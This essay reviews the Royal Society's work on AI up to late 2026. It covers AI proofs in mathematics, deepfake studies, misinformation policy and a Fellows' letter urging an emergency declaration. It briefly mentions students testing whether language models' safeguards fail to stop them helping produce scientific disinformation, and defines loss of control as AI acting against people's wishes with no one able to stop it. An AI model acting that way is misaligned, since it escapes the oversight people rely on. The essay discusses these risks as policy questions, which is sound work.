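In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, list the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, two Navier–Stokes problems about the motion of fluids, and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis was solved last, on 20 November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

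Three weeks before that, on 29 October, the Society held a meeting called "Mathematics in the age of AI", organised by two Fellows at Oxford, Ben Green and Jonathan Keating. More than 300 mathematicians and others came to the Society's London headquarters, and over 750 people attended online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) found standing room only at the venue and wondered whether a conference was what 42 Fellows had wanted when they wrote their September letter. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, had urged other mathematicians to support the letter.

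Green opened the meeting by saying that mathematics might be entering a golden age, but that "much of what we value is under threat". Luckhurst described the mood as focused and not all gloomy, with time for technical talk about recent number theory. Speakers discussed how AI finds and checks proofs, and whether human understanding still matters when it does. They also covered publishing, recognition, research culture and early-career prospects.

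The Society's summary note, published on 16 November, records a range of views on how mathematics may change and how mathematicians might respond, so no single opinion in it is the Society's position. The American computer scientist Richard DeMillo welcomes the meeting in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on his blog Number 10 (unrelated to Downing Street). He sees it as a sign that institutions now take the problem seriously. He argues that mathematics is reliable because people discuss and scrutinise proofs, and that machine-checked proofs produced in bulk bypass this process.

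### How well the 2024 report has held up

The worry about black boxes holds for most sciences but much less for mathematics. Nobody can fully explain how Claude arrived at its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can check whether the proof is correct. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, calls this property objective verifiability and notes that most other disciplines lack it. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so the invented hospital can only find out whether its model works on new patients by trying it on them. Noble's group was right about sciences like that, but opacity makes a finding unreliable only when nobody can check the result another way.

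Mathematics has a different difficulty, which the 2024 argument did not cover. Nobody is going to read all 17 million lines, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before they know why. Noble's group wanted researchers to be able to explain the model, whereas mathematicians now need someone to explain the result. DeMillo also has a point about human scrutiny, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to agree that the statement expresses what they meant. The risk of a mismatch is small for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and which mathematicians have studied for over a century, but larger for a new theory full of new definitions.

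The concern about private companies has proved the most justified. An Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's own model. Mathematicians from 15 universities raised the issue of proofs by proprietary models in the Leiden Declaration, which the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* describes. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) calls for infrastructure designed around academic needs, much as Noble's group had for science in general. Anyone can check a published Lean proof without the company's model, so universities have become more dependent on companies for finding proofs than for checking them.

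Noble's group was also right to worry about incentives, but the problem has changed. In 2024 the group feared that scientists would use AI badly because it looked impressive. In mathematics AI now does the work well, so a list of theorems is weaker evidence of the ability of the person who submits it. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. It argues that universities should hire people on the strength of talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers. The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard a week before the London meeting reached a similar view, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that academic incentives "must change accordingly". The Society's four recommendations from 2024 don't help hiring committees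 assess candidates whose papers may be largely the work of AI.

The group's picture of language models as assistants for routine work was sensible in May 2024, but it has aged worst. Noble's comparison with a scientific peer has lasted better. Tao observes that people can increasingly often get solutions to open problems without special expertise, which weakens the group's claim that AI specialists and subject experts must work together, at least for finding proofs. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, an October 2026 paper from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences quoted by Tao (2026), still describes human expertise as crucial for choosing questions, judging whether results are reliable and developing understanding. An academy of mathematicians has an interest in saying so. Its case is strongest on choosing questions and understanding answers, and weaker on checking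 proofs, because Lean already does much of the checking.

The group's emphasis on good data helps explain why mathematics changed before other subjects. Proofs are digital, a computer can check them, and an enormous amount of the literature is online. Tao thinks AI companies put mathematics first for these reasons. He finds AI much weaker where data are scarce or the answer depends on the physical world. A biologist studying 40 patients with a rare disease faces both problems, and the 2024 advice on sharing data and methods is as useful to that biologist now as when Noble's group wrote it.

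## What has the Society said about the harms and dangers of AI?

Besides unreliable research, the Society has since 2018 looked at misleading stories about AI, lost jobs, decisions that nobody can explain and false content online. People already faced these problems or could see them coming. The Society has written very little about AI that people can't control, which is much closer to the concern that 42 of its Fellows and Foreign Members raised with its President in September 2026.

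### Exaggerated hopes and fears

The public dialogue for the 2017 report left the Society with questions about how people picture AI. It explored them in four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Society published the workshops' conclusions in December 2018 in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*.

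Participants thought that English-language stories about AI tend towards utopia or disaster, and usually give the AI a humanlike body. An analysis of film subtitles found that films about AI repeatedly deal with control and its loss. Participants also objected to the stereotypes in these stories, such as hypersexualised female robots and stock pictures of white plastic men. Japanese fiction more often portrays robots as friends. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the review, offers the Japanese robot cat Doraemon as an alternative to the Terminator.

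The part that bears most on policy is about what happens when people expect too much or fear the wrong things:

| | Exaggerated hopes | False fears |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate | People lose confidence when the technology disappoints them | Killer robots distract people from bias, privacy and weak digital infrastructure |
| Regulation | Governments leave a growing industry without the rules or support it needs | Governments over-regulate, or spend time on something that needs no rules |
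| Money and use | Funders put too much into one fashionable field | People miss out on useful technology |

The workshops discussed nuclear power as an example of both. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US atomic agency, promised energy "too cheap to meter", and decades later people were still quoting this as an inflated claim. But some participants thought fear of nuclear accidents had been partly helpful, because it led researchers and engineers to take safety seriously early on.

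This advice is only useful to someone who can tell a false fear from a justified one, and the workshops produced no test for that. They treated humanlike AI as something that "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". Many experts would have agreed in 2018, but that view is a poor basis for policy now. The Society has since archived the project's page, *AI narratives*, as it did the machine learning page.

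The announcement also presents better portrayals as a way "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That is a strange goal for work on harm, because confidence is only worth having if it is justified.

### Jobs and explanations

In September 2018 the Society and the British Academy published a review of the evidence on AI and work. Forecasts at the time varied widely. A 2013 Oxford study had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, while researchers writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 9% in 2016 by looking at the separate tasks within each job. The academies expected considerable disruption, with some jobs lost, others created and many changed. Based on earlier technologies, they thought lower-paid and less qualified workers would suffer most and the wider gains would take time to arrive.

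The warning about a painful transition still seems right. The academies' guess about who would go through it is less reliable, because they thought AI was best suited to routine tasks. Language models can now write software and draft contracts, so well-paid graduates are exposed to it too.

The Society returned to black boxes in November 2019 with a briefing, "Explainable AI: the basics". It pointed out that people want explanations for different reasons. A developer wants to find a fault, a regulator wants to check that a system follows the rules, and someone refused a loan wants to know what to change. Developers can use a model simple enough to understand, or build a second tool that approximates a complicated one. Such a tool might alter the loan applicant's income slightly, check whether the decision changes, and repeat this for other details.

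With the second approach, the approximation can be wrong but sound convincing. The Society also warned that explaining a decision doesn't settle who is accountable for it. A bank could clearly explain an unfair refusal to an applicant, who would still need somebody with the power to overturn it.

### False content online

The Society's largest piece of work on harm is *The online information environment* (2022), which covers scientific misinformation, meaning claims presented as fact that go against an established scientific consensus. The working group found plenty of misinformation but doubted that it had much effect. In a YouGov survey of 2,019 people in July 2021, only about 5% denied that human activity causes climate change, and a similar share thought the Covid-19 vaccines were not at all safe. Fifteen percent thought 5G mobile technology was harmful to health.

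Small minorities can still do damage. After a theory linking 5G to Covid-19 went viral, people set fire to phone masts, and the head of British Telecom reported 40 attacks on staff, including the stabbing of an engineer.

AI mattered to the group mainly because of deepfakes, which are audio or video that AI has generated or altered so that people seem to do or say things they never did. A common method uses two neural networks, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. The Society worked with researchers from Oxford and Brown universities on two experiments to find out whether viewers can spot deepfakes.

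In the first experiment, as The Independent reported, one group watched five genuine videos and another watched four genuine videos and one deepfake. *Deepfake Detection With and Without Content Warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without any warning, people who saw the deepfake were about as likely to notice something out of the ordinary (32.9%) as those who saw only genuine videos (34.1%).

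In the second experiment, the researchers warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone, and everyone else selected at least one genuine video. Choosing one video at random would be right 20% of the time, although participants could choose more than one.

The video had neutral content, so viewers may be better at spotting a deepfake of a politician saying something outrageous, which they have a reason to doubt. But deepfakes have improved since 2021. The peer-reviewed version, Lewis et al. (2023), appeared in one of the Society's journals.

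The researchers concluded that a warning doesn't help viewers to see the fault for themselves, so they have to trust whoever added the warning. People who think the moderators are biased can ignore it. CESS, the Oxford centre for experimental social science that took part, quotes this conclusion on its website.

### The argument against removing false content

The working group advised governments and social media companies not to rely on removing scientific misinformation. It accepted that removal may be essential for illegal material, such as terrorist content. For false science it had several reasons to prefer other methods:

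- Open argument about evidence is part of how science works, and the consensus is sometimes unsettled. Facebook banned posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, then lifted the ban in May 2021.
- There was little evidence that removal reduces the harm, and it is hard to show that a particular post caused anyone to do anything.
- Bans can push people to sites where scientists and fact-checkers can't easily reach them, and can make the banned material more attractive to those who already distrust the authorities.
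- Checking claims is expensive, particularly for new platforms.

The group wanted platforms to leave most of this content up but stop advertisers from funding it, limit its spread and attach fact-checks. It also wanted regulation to go further in some ways. In its press statement, the Royal Society (2022) criticised the government's Online Safety Bill for focusing on harm to individuals and missing harm to society, such as delayed action on climate change.

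During the pandemic, the Labour Party had called for emergency legislation to "stamp out" anti-vaccine content, and Priti Patel, the Conservative home secretary, had urged social media companies to remove it. Their position is understandable, because bad medical advice can kill someone within weeks, and a label leaves it available to anyone who ignores labels.

The group replied that removal may only move the problem elsewhere. It cited an anti-vaccine video that got 376,000 views on a smaller site after YouTube and Facebook banned it. This example is weaker than it looks, because the video might have reached far more people had it stayed on YouTube. Having "little evidence" that removal works also doesn't show that it fails. The argument is much stronger for disputed science than for claims that are plainly false and dangerous, and the Facebook case shows that platforms can't always tell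 the two apart.

### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

ChatGPT came out ten months after this report, and text became as easy to fake as video. In October 2023, the Society held two events in preparation for the government's international AI Safety Summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One was a workshop with the science department on the safety risks that AI raises across scientific disciplines. In the other, about 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science tested whether language models would help to produce scientific disinformation, and found that the models' safeguards sometimes failed.

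An academy was well placed to hold these events. A climate scientist is more likely than a general tester to notice when an answer about climate is subtly wrong, and researchers in each field know best which uses of AI in it would be dangerous. But the Society published a note of the workshop discussion rather than a policy report, so Council made no new recommendations on the most capable models.

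### How little the main reports say about control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. In the 2017 report, Donnelly's group discussed control and security together in one short passage near the end of the chapter on research. It treated the subject as a technical challenge, alongside interpretability and privacy, and made no separate recommendation about it. This was reasonable for a report that looked five to ten years ahead and dealt with systems that each did one job.

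The same gap is harder to defend in 2024. Noble's group left AGI out of its report six months after governments met at Bletchley to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. The report was about AI in science, which partly explains the omission. But if AI can automate much of research, it may also speed up research on AI, so the group still had reason to consider where this might lead.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment of evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers loss of control and lists the Society among its reviewers, though reviewing the report doesn't mean the Society has taken a position of its own.

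### The letter of 16 September 2026

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* therefore asked the Society to speak about a subject on which it had published very little advice. The 42 signatories wrote as mathematicians to express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it means for humanity and civilisation. They also posted a version for others to sign, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). It had almost 200 signatures by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and Luckhurst reported another 500 later endorsements.

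The letter's signatories wrote that, in their own field, the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), a detailed account in Ukrainian, gives the rest of their reasoning. Their example was an OpenAI model's result connected with the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They thought there was a considerable chance that AI would overtake human mathematicians fairly soon.

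The signatories then argued that capabilities would also grow quickly in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, disinformation, and the development of biological and chemical agents. AI executives had been warning of disaster, with one estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. The signatories said nobody should dismiss such warnings as exaggeration, and that it would be too late to respond if the public understood the danger only once the consequences were obvious.

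They asked the Society to publicly recognise the situation as an emergency and to use its authority to take that message to government and the media. They did not propose a plan for regulation or a moratorium on large language models.

The letter also says that none of its signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". Green, introducing it on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, explained that independence matters because people who hear about existential risk often ask whether it is just hype from the companies or an attempt to protect their interests. Mathematicians can judge the progress for themselves, and Green thought they should say so loudly. Tao, also a member of the Society, supports the letter but couldn't sign it because of his collaborations with the AI industry.

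The rule makes the letter more credible but leaves out some expertise, since people who work with the companies often know the most about unreleased models and their safeguards. Tao's public support makes up for a little of that loss.

### How far the argument from mathematics goes

The claim about mathematics has held up extremely well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after the letter, and it is hard to think of a clearer sign that AI can do mathematics at the highest level.

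The step from mathematics to other fields is less certain, because most of them have nothing like a computer-checked proof. Parts of cybersecurity come close, since an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails, but biology usually needs experiments. The signatories' concern would still hold if progress were rapid in only one or two dangerous fields.

For a capable system to cause a catastrophe, somebody also has to misuse it or its makers have to lose control of it, and the safeguards have to fail. Being a great mathematician doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how likely that is. So the letter is strong evidence that AI is advancing very fast, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the result will be.

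### What the Society did in response

As of early December 2026, neither Nurse nor Council appears to have answered the letter publicly. The Society has not declared an emergency, but it does not seem to have said that it disagrees either. There may have been private discussions, and Council may still be considering the request.

The Society's most visible action was hosting the October meeting on AI and mathematics, which Green co-organised. Luckhurst quotes the organisers' aim of finding a "constructive path" forward. The meeting was useful, but it was mostly about what AI will do to mathematics, so it did not answer the letter, whose signatories had asked about what AI may do to humanity. Forty-two members of a self-governing body who write openly to its President about a possible threat to civilisation deserve a public reply, even if the answer is no.

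### Should an academy declare an emergency?

The signatories' best argument is that if an academy waits for a full assessment, the systems it assessed may be obsolete by the time it finishes. The Society has taken more than a year to produce its own reports. It can also reach people whom individual professors can't. If ministers suspect that the companies are exaggerating for profit, a warning from a body with no product to sell should carry more weight. The nuclear case from the 2018 workshops also supports the signatories, because some participants thought that fear had made people build in safety earlier.

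Other mathematicians have urged caution about claims for AI. Over 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, and The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they warned governments in particular not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) notes that the declaration also raises the use of expert advice in assessing such claims. The declaration came before the letter. Its backers' doubts about AI's abilities look out of date after the results of that summer and autumn, but the advice to have independent experts check companies' claims is still good. The letter's 42 signatories would probably agree, since they did roughly that for mathematics.

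The Society's earlier work contains a better case for restraint. The 2018 workshops warned that false fears can lead to bad regulation, and that the words scientists use for risk mean different things to different audiences. "Emergency" is one such word, since some people would hear a call to stop AI development and others a request for more funding, and the letter doesn't specify which is meant. In his foreword to the Society's 2022 report, the mathematician Frank Kelly wrote that scientists must be clear about "whether they are seeking to inform or seeking to persuade". The report also found that serious disputes among experts can spread to the public. The 42 are a small part of the Society's roughly 1,800 members, and if Council declared an emergency and prominent Fellows then objected, the public might remember the disagreement better than the warning.

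These are good reasons to be careful about the word, but they don't justify saying nothing. The Society could quickly publish what its experts think about the pace of progress, which dangers are supported by good evidence, and where those experts disagree. If that assessment supported the signatories, a declaration would be much harder for ministers to dismiss, and it could set out what they should do next.
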